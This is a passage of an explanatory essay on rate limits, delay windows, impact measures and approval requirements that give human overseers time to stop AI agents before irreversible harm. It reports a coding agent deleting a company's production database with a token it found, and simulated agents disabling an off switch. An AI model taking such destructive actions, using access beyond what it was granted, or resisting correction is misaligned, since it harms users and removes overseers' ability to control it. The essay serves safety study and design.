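In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent can always reverse its changes, because whether a state is feasible depends only on the current values of the attributes. Even so, the guarantee of improvement requires a rate limit, as Flo noted in the Alignment Newsletter. When a change is irreversible, the overseer has to act before the loss happens, which is a separate reason to limit an agent's speed.

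### Degrees of irreversibility

Whether people can undo a change in time and at acceptable cost depends on the circumstances, so borderline cases are common.

Even if a deleted file has a backup, the deletion is irreversible for a surgeon's patient when restoring the file takes two days and the surgeon needs it tonight. After a secret leaks, nobody can make people forget it, but the owner can sometimes make the information useless. For example, a company can change a leaked password in a minute. This doesn't work for leaked medical histories, because patients can't change them.

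Extinction is the standard example of an irreversible change, but some losses in nature are more reversible than others. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on the economics of uncertain and irreversible decisions, points out that a forest may grow back after farmers clear it and look just like the old one, though its ecology will differ. According to the chapter, people may even recreate extinct species one day, but this doesn't help anyone who needs the species in the meantime.

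A lost habit is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. Suppose office staff stop checking figures by hand because an agent does it for them. Any of them could start again next week. Ten years later, the people who knew how to check may have retired, leaving nobody to teach the others. No single day's change was irreversible, and nobody could say when the loss became permanent.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also mentions a method by Grinsztajn and others (2021) that helps an agent guess which changes are irreversible. If one state always comes before another in the agent's records, the agent infers that it cannot get back to the first from the second. An agent that has seen many vases break and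 none reassemble could learn this way that breaking a vase is permanent. The method has no formal guarantee of good performance. Because it needs past examples, it also offers little protection against a new kind of damage.

### The stopping condition

To stay within the safety margin, the overseer has to allow for everything that can change from when the harm starts until it ends.

That includes what the agent does during a whole review interval and the delay that follows, but some change may continue even after the agent stops. Goods already in transit still arrive, and a fire keeps burning after the machine that started it has shut down. The stopping condition is therefore

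speed × (review interval + delay) + run-on < safety margin,

where run-on is the change that continues after the stop order takes effect.

The 2020 paper has no such condition because its model contains no irreversible change. A small extension of the two-attribute example shows how the condition works. Suppose b cannot recover once it falls below 2, as a fish stock may collapse once too few fish remain to breed. If b starts at 9, the safety margin is 7 units. The agent moves 1 unit a day from b to a, the overseer reviews every three days, and the run-on is 1 unit.

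| Delay after the review | Change before the agent stops | Run-on | Total | b ends at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days | 5 units | 1 unit | 6 units | 3 (can recover) |
| 4 days | 7 units | 1 unit | 8 units | 1 (cannot recover) |

An irreversible change can take away the overseer's options without lowering true utility below its starting level. In the second row, b can no longer rise, so the best state, with both attributes at 5 and a true utility of 4.47, is permanently out of reach. An overseer who compared only the starting and final true utility would miss this loss and conclude that the agent had done no harm, because with a at 9 and b at 1, true utility is 3 + 1 = 4, the same as at the start.

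Rearranging the condition gives the speed that the agent must stay below:

(safety margin − run-on) ÷ (review interval + delay).

The highest safe speed is 1.2 units a day with a two-day delay and about 0.86 with a four-day delay. If the run-on alone is as large as the safety margin, no speed is safe unless slowing the agent also reduces the run-on.

The stopping condition applies in addition to the condition for improvement, and either can be the stricter one. At 1 unit a day, a weekly review was just frequent enough without a threshold, but with the threshold, a week's transfer uses up the entire safety margin and leaves no room for delay or run-on.

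The overseer also has to check the condition again at every review, because the margin shrinks as b falls. After three days, b is 6 and the margin is down to 4 units, but another full cycle would use 6. At this first review, the overseer must order the agent to stop, even though true utility has been rising the whole time. The overseer could slow the agent instead, but that order also takes two days to have an effect. By then b is 4, and the agent would have to stay below a third of a unit a day. An overseer who slows the agent earlier does not have to slow it so sharply.

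### The same condition in machine safety

Safety engineers have long used conditions of this kind. According to OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, US workplace rules require a minimum distance between the dangerous part of a press and the sensor that stops it. This distance must be greater than the time the press takes to stop multiplied by 63 inches a second, a standard figure for the speed of a hand. If a press takes a quarter of a second to stop, the sensor must be more than 15.75 inches away. Here the speed is the worker's, not the machine's, and the employer meets the condition by placing the sensor farther away instead of slowing anything down.

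Robots that share a workspace with people need a more detailed calculation of the safe distance. In *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, the minimum distance includes how far the person and the robot move while the system reacts and while the robot brakes. It also includes allowances for the person's reach and for errors in the measured positions. The minimum changes constantly with the speed and direction of both. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* adds that, under the relevant safety standards, engineers must base these distances on worst-case processing times.

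Both refinements apply to overseeing AI agents. An overseer who plans around their average response time will be too late whenever they are slower than average. They should also subtract any measurement error from the safety margin. With a two-day delay in the two-attribute example, the plan uses 6 of the 7 available units, so it is unsafe if the overseer has overestimated b by more than 1 unit.

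The comparison has limits. An engineer can measure a press's stopping time by stopping it a hundred times, but organisations rarely rehearse their response to a harmful AI agent. When the harm is of a new kind, they may not know how long they need to respond until they have done so. An overseer also may not know where the irreversible damage begins, whereas the engineer knows exactly where the blade is.

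### Thresholds that nobody can locate

An overseer might know only that the threshold for b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4. The plan that ends at b = 3 then has a 25% chance of crossing it. Slowing the agent to 0.8 units a day would leave b at 4 and remove the risk for the moment. But if the agent later lowers b to 3, the chance of crossing is 25% again, however slowly it gets there. A rate limit helps with an unknown threshold only if people use the extra time to find the threshold or to stop the agent before it gets there.

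People can't always rely on a visible warning. *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* (2018) studies systems that jump to a different state after some controlling condition passes a critical value. When the condition changes at a finite rate, the jump comes late, and how late depends on the rate. Somebody who waits for the jump before intervening may therefore act some time after the system passed its critical value. Random disturbances can also trigger the jump before that value is reached, so even somebody who knows the critical value needs to keep some distance from it.

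In other systems, the speed of change itself causes the damage. *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert* (2022) simulates a system under steady external change and random noise. At the same noise level, the system tipped into a different state after about 10 units of time on average when the rate of change was 1, and after about 9 when the rate was 1.1. It did not tip without noise at rates below 4/3, and it almost never tipped with noise but no steady change.

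In a system like this, a rate limit prevents the harm directly instead of just giving people time to respond. Some social changes may work similarly. A town might adapt if an employer automates a tenth of its jobs each year for ten years, but collapse if the employer automates them all at once. This is only an analogy, however, and an overseer can't use the simulation to work out how fast a change a town can withstand.

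Governments have also had to make rules for dangers they cannot locate precisely. The 1992 Rio Declaration states the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) saw a need for better rules for when information about the possible damage keeps arriving. The prospect of better information can be a reason to delay an irreversible act.

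### The value of waiting

The economic argument for waiting dates from 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry considered decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. If a decision cannot be undone, its benefits are uncertain and people can learn more by waiting, it may be better to delay even a project that looks worthwhile on average.

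Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent proposes to replace a company's accounting system and delete the old one. There is a 60% chance that this gains the company 50 and a 40% chance that it loses the company 60. The company could instead spend 5 to delay the decision and find out for certain which would happen.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act now, with no way back | 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 | 6 |
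| Wait, find out, then act only if the news is good | 0.6 × 50 − 5 | 25 |
| Act now, and undo a bad result for a total loss of 10 | 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 | 26 |

Acting at once has a positive average value, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would approve it. Waiting is worth 19 more because the company can skip the change in the 40% of cases where it would go badly. But if the company keeps the old system and can switch back cheaply, acting now becomes slightly better than waiting. Waiting is the better choice when

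cost of waiting < chance of a bad result × loss from a bad result.

With these numbers, the company should wait if it would lose more than 12.5 from a bad result. An overseer needs to delay only those of an agent's acts that would be hard to reverse. The argument doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the table compares averages.

The OECD chapter has a similar example about a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. If it does, preserving the forest permanently is worth 320, compared with 140 for preserving it now and clearing it later. If it doesn't, permanent preservation is worth only 60, while clearing it later is still worth 140. Owners who wait to find out can make the better choice in either case. The chapter points out that waiting is also better than committing to preserve the forest forever, as long as clearing it might turn out to be better. Waiting has a similar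 advantage over banning an agent's action outright, which would be worth 0 in the accounting example.

Economists measure the advantage of waiting in more than one way. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, while the option value used in investment theory is the net value of waiting. In the accounting example, the quasi-option value is 24 and the option value is 19, because the delay itself reduces the value by 5.

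The value of waiting varies widely in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of being able to learn more first made up over 75% of the average amount they were willing to pay. For an AI agent, the value of waiting probably depends mostly on how much the overseer can learn during the delay.

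### When waiting does not help

Waiting is pointless if nobody learns anything from it. In the accounting example, a company that pays 5 to delay and learns nothing still faces a decision worth 6 on average, so its total is 1. The OECD chapter makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve.

Waiting can also cause irreversible damage. The OECD's example is climate change. A government that postpones cutting emissions avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet continues to warm. Similarly, an overseer who delays an agent repairing a failing dam has to consider the risk that the dam breaks before the repair is finished.

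Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the argument for waiting can fail when people can get the information they need only by acting, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms. This matters for AI because some effects of an agent may not show up until people use it. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, find that the argument for waiting holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but that doesn't settle whether it holds for any particular agent.

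A rate limit can help in Charlier's case because it lets people learn from a small part of the change. If the company can learn about the new accounting system only by using it, it could move a tenth of its accounts first and wait to see what happens. If a bad result then costs a tenth as much, and delaying the other nine-tenths costs 4.5, the plan is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 6 − 4.5 = 23.1, compared with 6 for moving everything at once.

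Starting with a small trial works only if the trial does proportionally small damage. Releasing a few genetically modified plants may be as irreversible as releasing thousands, since plants reproduce. The same goes for an agent that publishes one secret or launches one self-copying program.

### Asking a mentor

When even a small trial is too dangerous, an agent has to learn without trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes this difficulty as a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever, but the agent has no way to tell which is which. It needs outside help because it may not be able to recover from trying the wrong one.

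In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues study an agent that faces T situations in turn. In each one, it either acts on its own or asks a *mentor*, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding it. If each action is 99.9% safe, the agent has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 situations. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The agent never sees the probabilities and can learn only from the mentor's answers.

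The model also assumes *local generalisation*, which means that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Formally, if the agent is in situation x and copies the mentor's action from situation y, its probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most

L × (distance between x and y),

where L is a constant.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the problem is impossible to solve in general, even with this assumption. If an agent asks questions ever more rarely as T grows, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided.

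Made-up numbers help explain the proof. A million situations fall at random along a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with no pattern from one section to the next. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. If L is 1, the average mistake has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all its mistakes is about 1 in 77,000. An overseer who looked at these mistakes one at a time might dismiss every one as negligible.

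### When both regret and questions vanish

The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that it can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of possible policies that includes the mentor's. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations do not cluster too heavily in any small region. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers a class can fit, and a class that could fit every pattern would be impossible to learn. Under either condition, the agent's regret and the frequency of its questions both approach zero as T grows. These conditions are also standard for learning when no mistake is catastrophic, so access to a mentor lets the agent learn under the same conditions even when some mistakes are catastrophic.

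At random times, the agent asks its mentor what to do, and it gives less weight to policies that disagree with the answers, which makes its mistakes rare. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every situation in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. Its remaining mistakes therefore happen only in fairly familiar situations, where local generalisation keeps the danger small.

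The 2024 model only requires the agent to avoid catastrophe, which it could often do by doing nothing useful. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues also require the agent to earn reward in a world that is never reset, where its actions determine which states it can reach later. They prove that, under the same conditions on the mentor's policy, the agent's average regret per step and the frequency of its questions both approach zero.

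In this paper, regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and then act independently. This is stricter than the measure in some earlier work, which compared the agent with a good policy only in the states the agent had reached. By that measure, an agent stuck in Hell counted as a success because no action there was better than another.

Progress towards self-sufficiency can be extremely slow. The bound on the frequency of questions shrinks in proportion to

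T^(−1/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If one number is enough, halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. With ten numbers, it takes about 4.2 million times as many. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that the agent could start with a set of past examples instead of learning everything from its mentor. They say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it must measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem.

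The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because an agent whose regret is close to zero is only about as safe as its mentor, who may be careless or mistaken. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for tasks where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists. But they also cite a result by Kosoy (2019) in which the mentor doesn't have to be brilliant. If the number of possible worlds is limited, an agent eventually does as well as possible with a mentor who is always safe and only sometimes chooses the best action.

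### What each approach needs from the overseer

In both of these papers, the mentor answers before the agent acts, and the world doesn't change while the agent waits. Real overseers can take anything from seconds to years to respond, so asking for help limits how often the agent can take unfamiliar actions. If each answer takes two days, the agent can take at most one such action every two days. That may be fine for an agent that reorganises a company's files, but an AI surgeon that meets something unexpected during an operation can't wait that long, so its mentor has to be present throughout.

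| | Rate limit with regular reviews | Asking before acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the overseer must know | How close the world is to irreversible damage | Which action is safe in the situation at hand |
| When they must respond | Within the delay that the limit allows for | Before the agent acts |
| How their workload changes | Reviews continue for as long as the agent runs | Frequent questions at first, then fewer |
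| What the agent must do | Stay below the limit | Recognise unfamiliar situations and wait |

The most important difference is probably what the overseer knows. A doctor may know that a particular drug would kill a patient but not how much more strain the patient's heart can take. She can then answer an agent's question about the drug but can't calculate a safety margin. A fisheries manager may instead have a good estimate of how small a stock can safely get but not know whether a particular boat should go out today.

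Asking also depends more on the agent than a rate limit does, because an outside control can enforce a rate limit even when the agent doesn't recognize that it is doing harm. An agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one won't ask, and the overseer may not learn of the mistake until the damage is permanent. A rate limit can serve as a backup here if the change the agent should have asked about is gradual rather than a single irreversible step.

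Gradual losses are the hardest for an agent to ask about. When the office agent checks its thousandth figure, the task is much like the previous 999. Unless its measure of similarity includes how much skill the staff have lost, the agent has no reason to ask whether to leave this one to them.

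## Ways to limit speed, and how they have worked

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the database and its backups with a single call to the company's cloud host, Railway. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people who had come to pick up their cars.

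A cap on actions per minute would not have helped, because the agent made only one destructive call. Even a cap of one such call a day would have allowed it. Capping the number of actions limits harm only when each action can do about the same small amount of harm, so designers have to decide what quantity to limit.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) is the hosting company Railway's own account of how an AI agent deleted a user's data. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that a deletion would help. It found an access token on the user's computer and sent the command through Railway's API, the interface that programs use. People who deleted data on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the API carried out the same command at once, even though programs act much faster than people.

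Railway recovered the data within three days and announced that it had extended the 48-hour window to the API. PocketOS was lucky, since its founder had at first thought the data was gone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

There are four main ways to slow an agent down or limit what it can change before people respond.

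| Design | How it works | What it bounds | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on actions or resources | A control outside the agent counts calls, money or data and refuses any excess | The quantity it counts | One permitted action can be a very large change |
| Impact measure | A formula scores the agent's changes, and designers subtract the score from its reward | Usually the total change | The formula, or the agent's own estimate, misses what matters |
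| Delay window | An order becomes final only after a fixed period | How soon a change becomes permanent | Nobody looks in time, or another route skips the wait |
| Approval | The agent waits for a person's consent | How many consequential acts can go ahead | People approve what they don't understand, or the agent doesn't ask |

### Caps on actions and resources

Caps are the easiest of these to enforce, because a program can count calls without assessing what each one does. They suit work made up of similar actions, such as sending routine emails. Caps can also be a first response when something looks wrong. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework recommends first slowing an agent's tool calls, then isolating sensitive resources, and shutting the agent down only in critical cases.

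A cap on records deleted per hour would have helped PocketOS more than a cap on calls. But the host would have had to work out how many records a command affected before running it, because a command that erases a whole storage volume doesn't list what is on it.

Railway could also have restricted what the agent could access. It already offered tokens that work for only one project or one environment, such as a test copy. The token the agent found gave access to everything in the account, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. A narrower token would have limited the agent's capability, though not its speed.

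A cap on speed can use the wrong unit. On 6 May 2010, a US fund manager used a program to sell about $4 billion of E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, bought the first contracts it sold. They then began selling too, and passed contracts back and forth among themselves. These trades all counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

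In a hypothetical example, if the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, the program can sell up to 900. If traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 30,000, it can sell up to 2,700, although no new buyer has arrived. The cap loosened just as the market became less able to absorb the sales. A cap that limited an AI agent to a fixed share of a system's activity would have the same flaw if other agents produced most of that activity.

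### Impact measures

An impact measure tries to score change itself, so that one enormous action counts for more than a thousand trivial ones. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent the objective

U = u − μR,

where u is its success at the task, R is its impact on the world and μ sets how heavily impact counts.

R measures how much the world with the agent switched on differs from a world in which nobody ever switched it on. Each world is described by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that an agent can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. In one version, the agent estimates the probability of each combination of values in both worlds, and R is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any combination.

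Armstrong and Levinstein also cap the task score u, so that success at the task can never outweigh unlimited impact. If doing nothing scores 0, u cannot exceed 1 and the penalty weight μ is 20, the agent will never choose a plan whose impact R is above 1/20. This limits the agent's total impact, however quickly or slowly it occurs.

Choosing μ is difficult. Designers could start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that after a million harmless reductions, the next one might take the agent from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. There may be no value at which the agent is both safe and useful. If people notice that the agent has done anything, they may talk about it, and this may affect economic policy or the development of AI. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that designers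 may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by the options that an agent closes off, which makes their measure especially relevant to irreversible change. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. (This R is not Armstrong and Levinstein's.) In the simplest version, it is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from x to y. If s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state used for comparison, the *relative reachability* penalty is

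d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0),

where the sum runs over all N possible states z. It is the average loss of reachability, and gains in one place don't cancel losses in another.

For example, three vases that can each be whole or broken have eight possible states. The agent can break vases but not mend them, so it can reach every state only while all three are whole. Unreachability, an older measure, depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline.

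| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The older measure gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability penalizes the agent for each additional vase it breaks, but by less each time. The third vase adds only 0.125 to the penalty, even if it is worth as much as the first.

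Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure in small simulated worlds. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushed a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. Agents with the unreachability penalty took that route, while agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer one. The choice of baseline mattered too. In a world where a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person, an agent whose baseline was the starting state removed the sushi so that nobody could eat it. In another world, the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The agent earned its reward by saving a vase from the end of a belt, then put it back because the vase would have broken in the baseline. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

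However, the researchers chose the strength of the penalty separately for each world, by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. Designers of real systems have no such score, so these results do not resolve Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about finding a safe μ.

A penalty also may not stop an agent from resisting human correction. In a fourth world, agents could disable an off switch that would have stopped them before they reached the goal. With one choice of baseline, they disabled it when their penalty counted only lost options and left it alone when the penalty counted every change in their options. But counting every change also makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

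Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of states, so a world with a million states would need a trillion comparisons. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states instead.

Somebody also has to decide which changes count. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. The size of PocketOS's loss also depends on the unit. The deletion took one API call and removed perhaps fewer gigabytes than a routine clear-out of old log files, but it removed the records on which the whole business ran.

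Naiff and Goel are fairly hopeful about this problem, because people who disagree about whether a change is good may still agree that it is large. Designers can also be cautious by counting a change as large if anyone affected would call it large. But the agent has to estimate its impact from its own understanding of the world. Abdelwahab notes that an agent may delete a storage volume without knowing that a business depends on it. An impact score based on that understanding would be low, so the deletion would go ahead.

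### Whether a penalty on each step limits speed

Krakovna and colleagues penalize the agent at every step, but this limits speed only if acting faster leads to a larger total penalty. If each step is compared with doing nothing at that step, an agent that breaks three vases one at a time receives penalties of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The total is 0.875, the same as the penalty for breaking all three at once. The agent therefore has no reason to go slowly, and the overseer gets no extra time.

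*All’s Well That Ends Well*, a 2022 paper by Charlie Griffin and colleagues, proves a general result of this kind. Its penalty charges the agent at each step for the increase in its distance, d, from the baseline. Ignoring discounting, the charges over T steps add up to

(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (d_T − d_(T−1)) = d_T − d₀.

The intermediate impacts cancel out, so the penalty depends only on the final impact. This is useful when a task requires a temporary change, since an agent can open a door and close it again without a penalty. But the agent also isn't penalized for harm it causes along the way, provided it restores everything by the end.

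A third kind of penalty applies at every step and is based on the whole distance between the current world and one in which the agent never acted. Early changes add more to the total penalty because they are counted again at every later step. Over ten steps, breaking the first vase at the start adds 10 × 0.5 = 5, while breaking it at the last step adds 0.5. This gives the agent a reason to delay its changes but not to spread them out. If it can choose when to act, it minimizes the penalty by making all its changes in one burst at the end, which is the worst pattern for an overseer who needs time to react.

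A penalty discourages speed if it rises faster than the change does. If the penalty is the square of each day's change, ten units in one day incur a penalty of 100, but one unit a day for ten days incurs a total of 10. The penalty has to apply to the total change in a fixed period, such as a day. If it applies to each action separately, an agent can split the ten units into 1,000 actions within a single second and reduce the total penalty to 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1.

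Even then, a penalty doesn't cap how much an agent can change the world, because the agent will accept the penalty if the reward for reaching its goal is large enough. The guarantee that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved requires a hard upper bound on change per unit of time. Designers could use an impact measure to set such a bound, by having an outside control stop the agent once its score for the day reached a fixed amount. They would still have to solve the problems of scoring, but would no longer have to find the right μ.

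### Delay windows

A delay window avoids most of the scoring. The agent gives its order at full speed, but anyone with the authority can cancel it for a fixed period. In effect, an irreversible change becomes reversible during that time. Abdelwahab's rule for Railway is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

The window has to be longer than the overseer takes to notice the change and cancel it. PocketOS's customers noticed the deletion quickly because people were standing at rental counters. But if the deletion, which happened on a Friday, had hit an archive that nobody opened until Monday, a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday, before anyone noticed. Anthropic discovered the false murder tip in Philadelphia after 72 days, so a 48-hour window would have helped only if somebody had reviewed the agent's work within that time.

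An overseer may also be unable to check every action before its window closes. If an agent orders 500 deletions a day and a person can examine only 50, the other 450 will become permanent unchecked. The overseer then needs to limit the agent's rate as well, or have another program pick out the deletions that deserve attention.

Every route to the same change needs the same delay, but it isn't clear which routes Railway's delay covers. Abdelwahab wrote in April that all deletions through the API now had the 48-hour window. On 18 June, a customer trying to clear out empty projects with Railway's command-line tool deleted a live one, along with data that merchants were using. Contradicting the April announcement, the company replied in the customer's support thread, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026), that deletions through the command line or the API take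 effect immediately and permanently, and that the window covers only the website's dashboard.

The April change may have covered the deletion of a single volume but not of a whole project, or the support reply may have described the old rule by mistake. The thread doesn't settle this, and it closed without a public report of whether Railway had recovered the data. Anyone who relies on such a window should probably test it first, by every route an agent could use, on data they don't need.

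The design doesn't work for every action. For example, nobody can take back a published secret. A delay before publication would help, but it would also hold up every harmless message. Delays suit deletions well because a host can keep a deleted file for two days, and the people who want it deleted can usually wait that long for it to disappear completely.

### Approval before consequential acts

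An approval requirement makes an AI system wait for a person to agree before it acts. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) proposed that AI systems ask for a person's consent before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK", so the AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

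This would let an AI's decisions take effect only as fast as people can understand them. A person who needs 15 minutes to understand each decision can approve at most 32 in an eight-hour day, however fast the AI works. Schulman thought the approach was feasible with the methods of the time and useful straight away, for instance against phishing.

He also called the idea deeply flawed. He expected strong pressure to drop it because it slows things down. He thought the most serious flaw was that regulators would face pressure to stop AI systems from doing things they should be able to do. He compared this to the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

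The PocketOS case shows a different weakness. Schulman wanted the AI system to enforce the rule itself, so the system, like an agent with a mentor, has to recognise when to ask. Cursor's agent treated the deletion as an ordinary step in a repair. Afterwards it wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given, which suggests that instructions alone are a weak safeguard. A control outside the agent, such as a host that refuses to delete a production database until a person confirms, doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

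Developers and governments have since tried to narrow what needs approval. Singapore's framework for AI agents lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and it refuses some high-risk tasks.

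The remaining actions may still be too many or too urgent for anyone to approve one by one. A program that defends a network may have to block an attack before a person can read the alert. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes that people make such decisions in advance. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", a class of actions that the machine may take at full speed, all of which must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any other action needs approval, and if there is no time to get it, the machine may not act.

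Under Ghanem's framework, whether an AI system may take an action without a person's approval depends on five properties: how much harm a mistake would do, whether people can undo it, how urgent the action is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence it. He treats reversibility as the most important, because a mistake that can be undone does limited damage. The same action can therefore need approval in one setting and not in another. For example, a program may disconnect a live server on its own if the organisation has tested automatic restoration, but otherwise a person has to agree first. Deleting a PocketOS volume would clearly have needed approval unless there was a working 48-hour undo, in which case the system could reasonably have been allowed to do it alone.

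There is good evidence that unsupervised speed is useful where mistakes stay contained. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 software flaws that the organisers had planted, as well as 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. The evidence for the envelope is weaker. Ghanem argues that checking a sample of actions within a good envelope catches more errors than approving every action at high volume, because of approval fatigue, but his framework has yet to be tested.

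The envelope also depends on somebody knowing which actions are reversible. Before April 2026, a PocketOS employee who had seen the undo button on Railway's website could easily have put deletions in the envelope without knowing that the API had no undo function.

### Trading halts

Financial exchanges have the best-documented speed limits on automated systems. They pause trading when prices move too far or too fast, so the limits depend on the result people care about rather than on the number of orders.

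The fund manager's sale on 6 May 2010 led to the flash crash. US regulators published their account that September in CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the sale: the fund's program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 that afternoon. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, prices stabilised, and then the E-mini began to recover, followed by a large fund that tracks the same index.

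The price stopped falling at around the time of the pause. CME Group's account puts the day's low for the main E-mini contract at 2:45:28 Eastern time, and staff slides from the SEC (2010) date the rebound from the pause. The low alone proves little, because a price can't fall while nobody is trading. But if the pause had only delayed the selling, the price would have fallen further when trading resumed. This is one event, though, and nobody can know what prices would have done without the pause. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that buyers with longer-term reasons to hold the contracts eventually stepped in and pushed prices up, which they might have done a little later anyway.

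Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to notice a crash, decide what to do and place an order, so the pause probably gave time mostly to other programs and to orders already on their way. It therefore isn't evidence that brief pauses let people supervise fast systems. Drum (2010), a journalist who covered the report when it came out, found it unsettling that these events no longer happened at human speeds. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke.

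The pause also left the program behind the selling unchanged. It resumed when the market did and kept selling until 2:51, but did little harm because prices were rising by then. If somebody pauses an AI agent and restarts it with the same goal, it will carry on as before too, but conditions may not have improved in the meantime.

The pause applied to one market, while many individual shares went on trading at absurd prices. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* notes that exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as errors. This second safeguard reversed trades that the pause had not prevented. The SEC and the exchanges then introduced pauses for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. This is a true rate limit because it is triggered by the amount of change within a set time.

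### Longer halts in March 2020

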